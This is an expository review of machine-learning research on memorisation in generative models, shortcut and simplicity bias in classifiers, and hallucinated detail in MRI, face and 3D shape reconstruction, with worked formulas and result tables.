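Diffusion models also start memorising late in training. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained models with about half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Every model first got better at producing new pictures and only later began to copy. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training pictures, and the same was true of a text model trained on 64 to 1,024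 passages.

They also repeated the test of two networks with separate training sets, using 2,048 faces each, and tracked the outputs during training. The two networks produced nearly identical faces at first, but the faces became less alike as each network's outputs moved closer to its own training pictures. The number of pictures at which Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw memorisation stop therefore depends partly on how long they trained their networks.

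In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on small greyscale images of faces and measured when they began to generate good faces and when they began to copy the training images. A network with four million parameters needed about 100,000 training steps to generate good faces, regardless of how many faces it trained on. It began copying after about 300 steps per training face, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and three million for 10,000. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

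Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so networks with larger sets trained on each picture as often as networks with smaller ones. Larger sets still delayed copying, so less frequent repetition does not explain the delay. Favero and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. To copy a picture, the network must learn a sharp pull towards that picture alone. With $P$ pictures, this pull accounts for only a $1/P$ share of the loss. Weaker patterns take longer to learn, as they did in the linear networks of Rubruck and colleagues.

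Attri and Guth's results suggest a similar rule for image classifiers trained on random labels. Reaching 95% training accuracy on $n$ images took close to $a + b/n$ passes through the data. Multiplying by $n$ gives $an + b$, so the total amount of training grows linearly with the number of images, plus a fixed amount $b$.

Bonnaire and colleagues argue that a network never starts copying if it is trained on enough pictures, and that the number needed depends on the network. With 32,768 faces, the errors on training and new faces were still close after 11 million steps. But under the rule of 300 steps per face, copying should start at about 10 million steps for that set, so it is unclear from this run alone whether copying would never begin or would only begin much later.

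Stopping training early prevents copying, but a network still can't learn structure that its data is too small to reveal, and the more structure there is, the more variety it needs. Favero and colleagues trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Learning all the rules takes about $v m^{L+1}$ strings, where $v$ is the number of symbols, $m$ is the number of ways to expand each one and $L$ is the number of levels. With 16 symbols, 4 expansions and 3 levels, this comes to 4,096. A network trained on 256 strings produced grammatical strings only after it had begun to copy, while one trained on 16,384 produced new grammatical strings well before any copying. A grammar with five levels needed about 10,000 strings, and a network trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels but never the deepest.

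### When more classes mean more copying

One experiment seems to contradict the rest. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained 3D shape generators on equally sized datasets drawn from 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes. Memorisation rose moderately as the number of classes grew. Shape quality barely changed between 32 and 100 classes, so worse output does not explain the trend.

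The researchers measured memorisation by comparing how close generated shapes and real shapes left out of training came to the nearest training shape. If the generated shapes are closer on the whole, the model is memorising. They generated shapes from the text prompts used in training, which they say may make memorisation look stronger than it is. They also found that larger training sets reduced memorisation, in line with the work on pictures.

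Adding classes without adding examples leaves fewer examples of each kind. In a set of 50,000 shapes, the size that Pu and colleagues used for their main model, 16 classes have 3,125 shapes each on average and 100 classes have 500. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give a theory in which this is the number that matters. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a random example falls within a set distance of a point $x$. A training set of $P$ examples then has on average

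$$P \times p(x)$$

examples near $x$. Where this number is large, the model can blend neighbouring examples into something new. Where it is far below one, a training example usually has no neighbours, and the model copies it. The theory describes an idealised model with a very large number of input dimensions, but experiments with small photographs agreed with it. Isolated training pictures were copied more often than those with close neighbours, and classes with more internal variety were copied more. One model could copy in sparse regions and generate new pictures in dense ones.

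This explains most of the results. Going from 100 faces to 100,000 fills the same range more densely, and so does going from 64 regression tasks to 32,768, even though the total number of sequences stays the same. Going from 16 object classes to 100 widens the range and spreads the same number of shapes more thinly.

It also explains why narrow prompts encourage copying. Pu and colleagues found more memorisation when they described each training shape in a paragraph instead of a phrase, since fewer shapes fit a detailed description. Gu and colleagues attached random labels to 50,000 small photographs, which divided the training set into smaller groups without adding any information about the pictures. When they asked their model to generate pictures by label, more than 65% of the results were copies, compared with none when there were no labels.

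Another result from Gu and colleagues does not fit. Copying fell slightly when they raised the number of classes from 1 to 10 while keeping the number of photographs fixed, and it also fell when they mixed more varied dogs into a set of dog pictures. Pu and colleagues point out that these tests used at most 2,000 photographs from a collection with little variety. Gu and colleagues were also looking for the largest training set that a model would copy almost completely, which was about 1,000 photographs. In a set that small, nearly every picture may already be isolated, so more variety would barely separate them further, and the difficulty of storing varied pictures would matter more. Testing this guess would mean varying the number of classes at several dataset sizes within one collection.

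Copying one training example and returning a template are different failures, so the result for 3D shapes does not make uniform data safe. In the regression experiment, the model never saw the same sequence twice, but 128 million different sequences from a single task would still teach it to ignore the prompt. Thousands of photographs of the full Moon would also cover their narrow range densely, and a generator trained on them might copy none of them and still draw the same face every time.

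## Why networks prefer the easier feature

Varied training data rules out many shortcuts, but more than one rule usually still fits. Which one a network learns depends partly on predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data) and availability (how easily the network can extract the feature from the input). A network can learn to rely on a more available feature even when another feature predicts the answer better.

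### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability separately. Each artificial example started from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matched the example's label with a fixed probability, which was the feature's predictivity. They multiplied each number by a scale factor, which set the feature's availability, and spread the result across the 100 values the network received. Scaling a feature up adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would ignore the scale. The researchers measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

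In every case, the core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks favoured whichever feature had the larger scale. They favoured even a less predictive shortcut if its scale was large enough. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, adding layers increased the bias towards the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) were also more biased than linear networks trained on the same data.

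In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square predicted the label, and the size of each shape determined how available its colour was. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than animals do, which may help explain why networks identify cows by grass. Tests with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds support this. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the network more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background.

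Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with two layers. A linear network has no preference for available features, but a ReLU network relies more on the feature with the larger value of

$$a \times \mu$$

Here $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ is the distance of its average from zero for each label, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. By this formula, the network prefers the 85% feature once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The formula predicts which feature the network prefers, but not how strongly. The proof uses an approximation of the ReLU network and assumes that examples of the same class differ little.

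### Simple rules crowd out complex ones

A feature can also be easy to use because a simple rule can turn it into an answer. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the labels. The boundary needs one piece if low values mean one label and high values the other, and four if the labels alternate across five bands.

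In one well-known test, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on a small colour photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half of the picture was enough to classify it. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, then shuffled one half at a time across the pictures. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

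Adding more complex features did not make the networks use them. In an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the simple one. In another, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on an ordinary test. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100% with the same amount of data. The preference for simplicity can therefore lower accuracy even when conditions have not changed, a harm that the usual definition of a shortcut leaves out.

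*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the pictures of digits and vehicles. It treats the networks' top-ranked components as their most important features and reaches the milder conclusion that networks are generally sensitive to the photographs. If so, the original networks may have learned something about cars and trucks that never affected their answers.

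In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on mixed combinations, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. Three very different architectures, each trained ten times, all relied on colour. When colour no longer determined the label, they relied on size instead. With photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, which shows how such preferences can become a social problem.

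To estimate the complexity of each feature, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn it:

| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is also the order in which their convolutional network preferred the features. Their explanation is that simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. Earlier work found that the probability $p(f)$ of getting a function $f$ from random weights is roughly at most

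$$2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of the function, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. As the description gets longer, the limit falls exponentially. The researchers saw something similar after training. When they disturbed the weights of a network that used orientation and trained it again, it drifted towards colour, while a network that used colour returned to colour even after a large disturbance. The formula itself describes random weights and sets only an upper limit, so it cannot predict what training will find.

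### The first feature removes the error signal for the second

A feature learned early can also prevent a network from learning another one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to log loss. Suppose there are two labels, and let the margin $m$ be the strength of the network's output in favour of the right one. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the correction that the example contributes to any weight is proportional to

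$$\frac{1}{1+e^m}$$

All features share this factor, which leads to the following sequence:

1. At the start, the margin is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. The network begins to learn both features, but the more available one grows faster.
2. The faster feature raises the margin on every example that contains it. At a margin of 5, the factor is 0.0067.
3. The slower feature now receives a correction about 75 times weaker than at the start, although it is as predictive as before, and its growth almost stops.

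Memorised exceptions had the same effect in the cows and camels example. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation to describe how frequent features keep a network from learning less frequent ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, their network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly to open a gap just wide enough for a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. The vertical coordinate was as informative as before, but the network could now reach a low loss without it.

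They also prove that strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to another. The proof treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights and covers two labels and two features. The features must differ in strength and overlap slightly in the examples that contain them. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity and availability, so the theory cannot separate their effects.

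Real photographs show a similar pattern. When Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair, blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the error signal from vanishing, raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour.

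Suppose a network is trained on a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. It can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows. The games still contain everything it needs to learn chess, but once it follows the arrows, it has no error left to learn from.

### Large clusters set the fastest direction

Some features also correspond to the directions in which training moves fastest. The neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for studying this, records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks the kernel stays nearly constant, and the training error splits into independent directions. With squared error, the share of the error left in direction $i$ after time $t$ is

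$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the direction's eigenvalue, which sets its speed. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the slower error remains when the faster one has fallen to 1%.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work out which directions a network learns quickly when the data form clusters. A set of bird photographs that usually pairs each kind of bird with the same background might have a large cluster of waterbirds over water and a small one of waterbirds over land. In a linear network, directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Directions that separate a small cluster from a large one nearby have small eigenvalues, so the network learns them later.

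The imbalance can last after training has finished. In a simple case, the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions at a distance of 1 from zero. The final weight on a cluster's direction then has the size

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + \sigma^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the examples and another holds 5%. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33. With no variance, both weights are 1 and the imbalance disappears. The formula has the same form as the best weight for a noisy observation, with a rare pattern taking the place of a faint signal.

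Lim and colleagues therefore object to theories that assume little variation within a class, including that of Hermann and colleagues. The two papers also seem to disagree about linear networks, which Hermann and colleagues found relatively unbiased. This is partly because they measure different things. Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance on a shortcut that exceeds an ideal classifier's, while Lim and colleagues count all of a feature's influence, including the part the training data justifies.

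Experiments with ResNet-18 on standard shortcut datasets matched the linear theory. The shortcuts predicted the labels less well than the core features but lined up better with the fast directions. Lim and colleagues also show that large clusters can still dominate when a penalty limits the margin, so the pursuit of large margins, which earlier work treated as a main cause of shortcut learning, cannot be the only cause.

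### A proof for the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, tracks how a network learns two competing features over a whole training run. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each either 1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two values differ, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. Neither value gives any information about the answer by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third value is a spurious feature that the network can use directly, and it matches the answer in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The other values are random.

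Training goes through three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each unit's weight on the spurious value takes the sign that helps prediction.
2. That weight then grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 10 for inputs with 100 values. The network soon answers by the spurious value alone.
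3. Most examples now have large margins, so the error signal shrinks. The spurious weight keeps growing slowly, while the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially weaker.

As $d$ increases, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature matches the answer and 0% on the rest. This happens even when the network has enough training data that it would learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

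The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network that receives new examples at every step. It requires small starting weights, a small learning rate and large batches, so that each step averages the corrections from many examples. Only the third stage requires the spurious feature to be almost perfect, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer.

With more exceptions, the outcome can change. In simulations with 100 values, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified version with one unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

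$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This gives a rate of 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The rate approaches zero as the exceptions disappear. The calculation ignores how the growing XOR weight affects the margins, and there is no full proof for this case yet.

A theory from Li and colleagues seems to conflict with the XOR proof. They model training as a game in which examples compete to direct the updates, and conclude that using the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while small random batches favour core features. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias and adding noise to the pictures increased it. The two results may be compatible, because the XOR proof requires large batches, which make each step resemble one on the whole dataset. But Li and colleagues also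 assume that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, whereas in the XOR proof the part for the core feature never develops.

### Shortcuts as short descriptions

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features by the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest way to record the labels of the training examples. The record consists of a rule, plus the information needed to recover each label from the rule's prediction. For $N$ examples, its expected length is

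$$\text{total bits} = L + N \times c$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $c$ is the average number of bits per label. For a rule that is right with probability $q$, and that states this probability correctly, $c = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$.

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the core rule takes 500 bits and is right 99% of the time. The shortcut then costs 0.469 bits per label and the core rule 0.081. For 1,000 examples, the totals are 479 bits for the shortcut and 581 for the core rule, so the shortcut is shorter. For 2,000 examples, they are 948 and 662, and the core rule is shorter. The totals are equal at

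$$N = \frac{500 - 10}{0.469 - 0.081} \approx 1{,}260$$

The next table changes only how often the shortcut is right.

| Shortcut is right | Bits per label | Examples before the core rule is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.722 | about 760 |
| 90% | 0.469 | about 1,260 |
| 95% | 0.286 | about 2,380 |
| 98% | 0.141 | about 8,080 |
| 99% | 0.081 | never |
| 100% | 0 | never |

If the data is so uniform that the shortcut is never wrong, the shortcut's total length stays at 10 bits however many examples there are. Even a perfect core rule would be 490 bits longer. More data of the same kind cannot make the core rule the better choice, but examples where the shortcut fails can.

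Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was small or large, and they could use its shape, its colour or a watermark at the edge of the picture. The researchers varied how well these features predicted the label and how many watermark patterns there were. The theory predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch between features. These predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes, although the networks switched gradually.

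Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ from how quickly a network learned each feature. A feature that takes few examples to learn counts as simple, so this measure is close to availability. The theory can therefore predict when a network will give up an easy feature, but it does not explain why that feature was easy. It also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, whereas real networks often mix them.

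### When the preference for simplicity helps

The preference for simple rules is also a leading explanation for why large networks generalise. They have enough capacity to memorise randomly labelled pictures, yet they often learn general rules when the labels make sense. A simple rule that fits many varied examples is unlikely to fit them by chance. When the data is uniform, however, a wrong simple rule can fit just as well as the right one, and the network may learn it instead.

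Gradient starvation can be useful. Once the main features predict the labels well, the network receives little signal to fit weak or accidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this protects it from overfitting as long as those features remain reliable in use.

In Marty and colleagues' digit experiment, watermarks predicted the labels better than the digits' shapes did, but only within the training conditions, and the networks had to learn many patterns to use them. At intermediate dataset sizes, the networks relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the watermarks and became less robust. Collecting more examples can therefore help a network give up a simple shortcut but later lead it to adopt a complicated one.

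The preference for easier features can also be strong enough to prevent learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which researchers used this preference to construct noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn.

### What counts as simple

These theories define simplicity differently. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of a decision boundary, Scimeca and colleagues count parameters, and Marty and colleagues count bits. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the field's several notions of simplicity are not equivalent. One of the most common is based on frequency, and holds that networks learn smooth, slowly varying patterns before fine detail.

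Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tested the frequency account on practical tasks such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Their networks based most decisions on a few smooth components of the pictures, such as shading, although finer components predicted the labels better. Removing the smooth components from the training and test pictures raised accuracy on ordinary tests by up to 10% for these tasks, but by only 0.6% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of objects. Large pretrained models sometimes also relied too heavily on smooth components.

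Frequency does not explain every preference, however. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, which is fine detail, rather than by overall shape. Hermann and colleagues' notion of availability fits this case better, because texture can cover much of a picture.

*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often, which in nature happen to be simple. The cluster theory of Lim and colleagues is close to this view. But in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, colour, shape, size and orientation each gave the answer in every training picture, and the networks still relied on colour. How often a feature occurs across the examples cannot explain that preference, although the number of pixels that carry it might.

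Most of the direct evidence still comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which leads researchers to build datasets with obvious features. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer and prove that the bias occurs in them. The other proofs described above cover linear, very wide or two-layer networks. The experiments show similar preferences in larger image networks, but no theory yet predicts from a photograph collection alone which feature a large network will use.

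## Image and shape reconstruction that returns a typical example

A photograph of a cow on grass contains enough information to identify the cow, even if a network relies on the grass. Reconstruction tasks often start with too little information to determine the original. A fast medical scan, a tiny picture of a face or a single photograph of a chair fits many different originals, and mathematicians call such a task ill-posed. The measurement rules out most candidates, and the model selects among the rest using a prior, meaning its assumptions about which originals are likely. If the prior comes from training data with little variety, the model usually returns a typical example, which can look flawless and still be wrong about the detail that matters.

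### Separating the measurement from the prior

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, show how to work out which errors come from the prior. They describe a scanner by

$$g = H\theta + n$$

where $\theta$ is the true image, $H$ is a table of numbers that describes how the scanner works, $n$ is noise and $g$ is the measurement. Every image is the sum of two parts, $\theta_{meas}$ and $\theta_{null}$. The measurement determines the first part reliably. The second part, the null component, leaves no trace in the measurement, or one too faint to recover, so the prior has to supply it. The small craters missing from the blurred picture of the Moon were a null component in this sense.

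Suppose a camera records only the average of two neighbouring pixels. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.7, it records 0.5. The measured component is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the null component is $(-0.2, 0.2)$. Every pair of the form $(0.5+d, 0.5-d)$ gives the same reading. A network trained on pictures in which the left pixel is always brighter by 0.4 returns $(0.7, 0.3)$, which fits the reading exactly but swaps the two true values.

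If noise raises the reading to 0.6, the network returns $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the total error is $(0.5, -0.3)$. The noise contributes $(0.1, 0.1)$ of this error and the prior contributes $(0.4, -0.4)$. Bhadra and colleagues call the second part a hallucination map. In general, it is the output's null component minus the true image's null component, counted only at pixels where the output's null component is not zero. A companion map for the measured component needs only the measurement, but the null map needs the true image, so nobody can compute it for a new patient.

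They tested the maps on simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the usual data. One method was a U-Net, a common type of image network, trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The other two used no training images. The table gives the median similarity to the true image (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) in the regions where each method's map showed structured errors.

| Method | Adult brains | Children's brains, epilepsy surgery dataset |
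|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adult brains | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Penalty that favours smooth images | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Untrained network fitted to each scan | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The learned prior greatly improved reconstructions of familiar brains but hardly helped with unfamiliar ones, where the U-Net also added distinct false structures that the other methods did not. The children's scans also came from different machines, so the test cannot separate the effect of anatomy from that of equipment. All three methods produced one false structure caused by errors in the simulated measurement. It appeared on the ordinary error map but not on the hallucination map, which is the distinction the maps were designed to make.

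### Looking up a shape instead of inferring it

In the late 2010s, several networks could turn one photograph of an object into a complete 3D model, including the side facing away from the camera. People assumed that they worked out the shape from cues such as shading and perspective. Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, tested this by building two rivals that could only recognise objects:

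- Clustering: they sorted the training shapes into 500 groups and averaged the shapes in each. An image classifier then picked a group, and the answer was always that group's average shape.
- Retrieval: a network turned the photograph into a description of 512 numbers, and the answer was the training shape with the most similar description.

For each group, the average shape was close to the best single prediction for all members, because the researchers chose the cut-off for filling in a cell to maximise the average overlap with those members.

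The test used all 55 classes of ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, although earlier work often used only the 13 largest. Each shape filled some cells in a 128 by 128 by 128 grid. The overlap score was the number of cells that both the reconstruction and the true shape filled, divided by the number that at least one filled. Two shapes of equal volume that share 60% of their cells score 60/140, or 0.43.

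Retrieval had the highest mean and median scores and came first in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat two of the three leading networks, AtlasNet and OGN, and was competitive with the third, Matryoshka Networks. For one motorcycle, the three networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, clustering scored 0.46 and retrieval scored 0.57. None of the methods was very accurate. Half of the retrieval answers scored below 0.43, and Tatarchenko and colleagues show that even a score of 0.59 allows considerable differences in shape.

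They also compared the full spread of scores within each class, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They found no significant difference between the networks and the two rivals for the vast majority of classes. This is limited evidence, since a test can miss a real difference and two methods can earn similar scores in different ways. Still, these scores gave no reason to believe that the networks inferred shape.

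The data made recognition unusually effective. A baseline that used the correct answer to choose the closest training shape easily beat every other method, so the training set already contained something very similar to a typical test object. ShapeNet also aligns all the objects in a class, so every chair faces the same way, and most networks produced shapes in that standard orientation whatever the camera angle. A network could therefore recognise a chair and return a standard one without estimating the object's orientation in the image.

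When the researchers had the methods produce shapes as seen from the camera, the scores of OGN and Matryoshka Networks fell slightly and those of retrieval fell more. Retrieval was no longer clearly the best on a stricter measure of surface accuracy. Some of retrieval's drop may have occurred because each view of an object now counted as a separate shape, which left less capacity for each object. But earlier work by Shin and colleagues, which the paper cites, had also found that networks perform much better on new classes when they use the camera's viewpoint.

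*Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (Bechtold, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger case that whole-object priors were at fault. The researchers gave networks the exact distance to every visible point, which should make the visible side almost trivial to reconstruct. A network trained on single chairs still failed to reproduce two chairs standing together. To address this, the researchers trained extra networks on small patches of the input and averaged their predictions with those of a network that used the whole input. The table shows results after training on planes, cars and chairs. The F-score is roughly the percentage of the surface in the right place.

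| Method | Chairs | Classes absent from training | Two objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONet, one prior for the whole object | 40.8 | 29.3 | 18.3 |
| LDIF, the best earlier method | 62.1 | 32.1 | 16.4 |
| Combined whole-object and patch networks | 53.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The combined networks covered a wider range of shapes but were less accurate than LDIF on chairs. LDIF was also better on the absent classes by a second measure, which penalises large local errors more heavily. On pairs of objects, the combined networks did better by both measures. When trained only on lamps, they still scored 47.1 on other classes, against 26.8 for ONet. Like the image generators with narrow receptive fields, they could recombine familiar parts because they had not learned only whole objects.

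### Tumours that follow the training mix

The 3D experiments used an existing collection, whereas Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, directly controlled how uniform their training data was. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI brain image (FLAIR) into another (T1), and varied the share of T1 training images that contained a tumour from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Using three training losses at each share produced 33 models. They tested each model on 300 new images, 53% of which showed tumours, and used a separate network to judge whether each converted image contained one.

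| Training loss | What lowers the loss | Result as the tumour share rose |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | output that passes for a real T1 image and converts back to the original | many more tumours in the output |
| Conditional GAN | output that passes for the real partner of the input | steadier diagnoses, but pixel errors that changed with the share |
| L1 | output pixels close to the correct ones | little change, except for large errors at 0% |

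In the two GANs, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish converted images from real ones. If none of the real T1 images has a tumour, the discriminator can use a tumour to identify a converted image, so the converter can lower its loss by removing it. If all the real T1 images have tumours, the converter can lower its loss by adding one. CycleGAN's requirement that the image convert back should discourage these changes, but a network can encode the information needed for that elsewhere in the image, so the visible tumour can still disappear.

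The L1 loss averages the absolute errors of individual pixels and does not measure whether the whole image is typical. Cohen and colleagues point out that a few tumour pixels in the training set are enough for a network to learn how to convert them. The network trained on 0% tumour images had no such pixels to learn from. Training on 100% tumour images still produced a network that converted healthy brains well, because every image of a tumour also contains healthy tissue. For this loss, variety among patches mattered more than variety among whole images, as it did for the convolutional networks trained on a single 7.

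The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the loss. CycleGAN trained on unpaired images, and its FLAIR set stayed half healthy while the share of tumours in its T1 set changed. The other two models trained on matched pairs, so their two sets always had the same share of tumours. The network that classified the images was also only 80% accurate, but the images themselves support its results. Even when it classified every version of an image correctly, tumours tended to shrink at one end of the range and grow at the other, though less so with L1.

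### A plausible face with the right pixels

A reconstruction can match its input and still show the wrong person. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a method from Duke University that enlarges a picture of a face by up to 64 times in each direction. The method searches the outputs of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, for one that matches the input when shrunk, to avoid the blurred average that squared error favours. The paper shows clearly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture. Duke Today's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (2020) said that the method creates faces of people who don't exist, and named medicine as a possible use.

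VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported that an online tool built on PULSE returned a white man when given a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama. Menon and colleagues considered whether the search failed more often for some groups, since their first public code returned a face even when it had found no match. The search succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and up to 90.2% in other groups, a gap they considered too small to be the main cause. StyleGAN itself seemed a more likely cause, and they cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

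Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* that a skewed generator is only part of the problem. When they applied PULSE to a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs.

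Their explanation is a short calculation. Suppose that even the most cat-like blurred picture is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The weight for a dog is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ and the weight for a cat is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so the chance of a dog is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A method that always picks the likelier animal therefore draws a dog every time, even though dogs make up only 80% of the training data. PULSE does not calculate these probabilities, so this explains the direction of its errors better than their exact rates.

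Jalal and colleagues propose drawing the answer at random, in proportion to how likely each candidate is. In the example, the method would draw a dog two times in three and a cat otherwise. Accuracy for that picture would fall from 6/9 to 5/9. Over the whole population, the number of cats reconstructed as dogs would equal the number of dogs reconstructed as cats. But there are four times as many dogs, so each cat would still be four times as likely to be reconstructed wrongly. They prove that when one group is a majority and the measurement can confuse it with others, no method can both keep the groups' shares correct and give every group the same error rate. With random draws, a user can at least run the method again and see how much the answers differ.

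### Fast brain scans

MRI scanners collect data line by line, which is slow, so engineers skip some lines and use software to fill the gaps. For the second fastMRI challenge, Facebook AI Research and the New York University School of Medicine released thousands of complete brain scans and held back 894 for the evaluation. The organisers removed three quarters or seven eighths of the lines, and eight groups tried to recover the full images. Six radiologists then judged how well the finalists' images showed signs of disease.

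Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, report that some networks turned an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a blood vessel or a groove in the brain. One network added a false vessel, possibly because of distortion from surgical staples, and another added a false bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft.

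These images had high SSIM scores. The score was still useful for ranking, since the radiologists preferred the finalist with the highest score in 16 of 18 cases. But a false vessel covers few pixels, so it barely changes SSIM, which is averaged over the whole image. Muckley and colleagues did not count the hallucinations or vary the training data, so their results show that such errors occur, but not how often or whether uniform data caused them. Still, one would expect a prior learned mostly from normal tissue to turn a lesion into normal anatomy.

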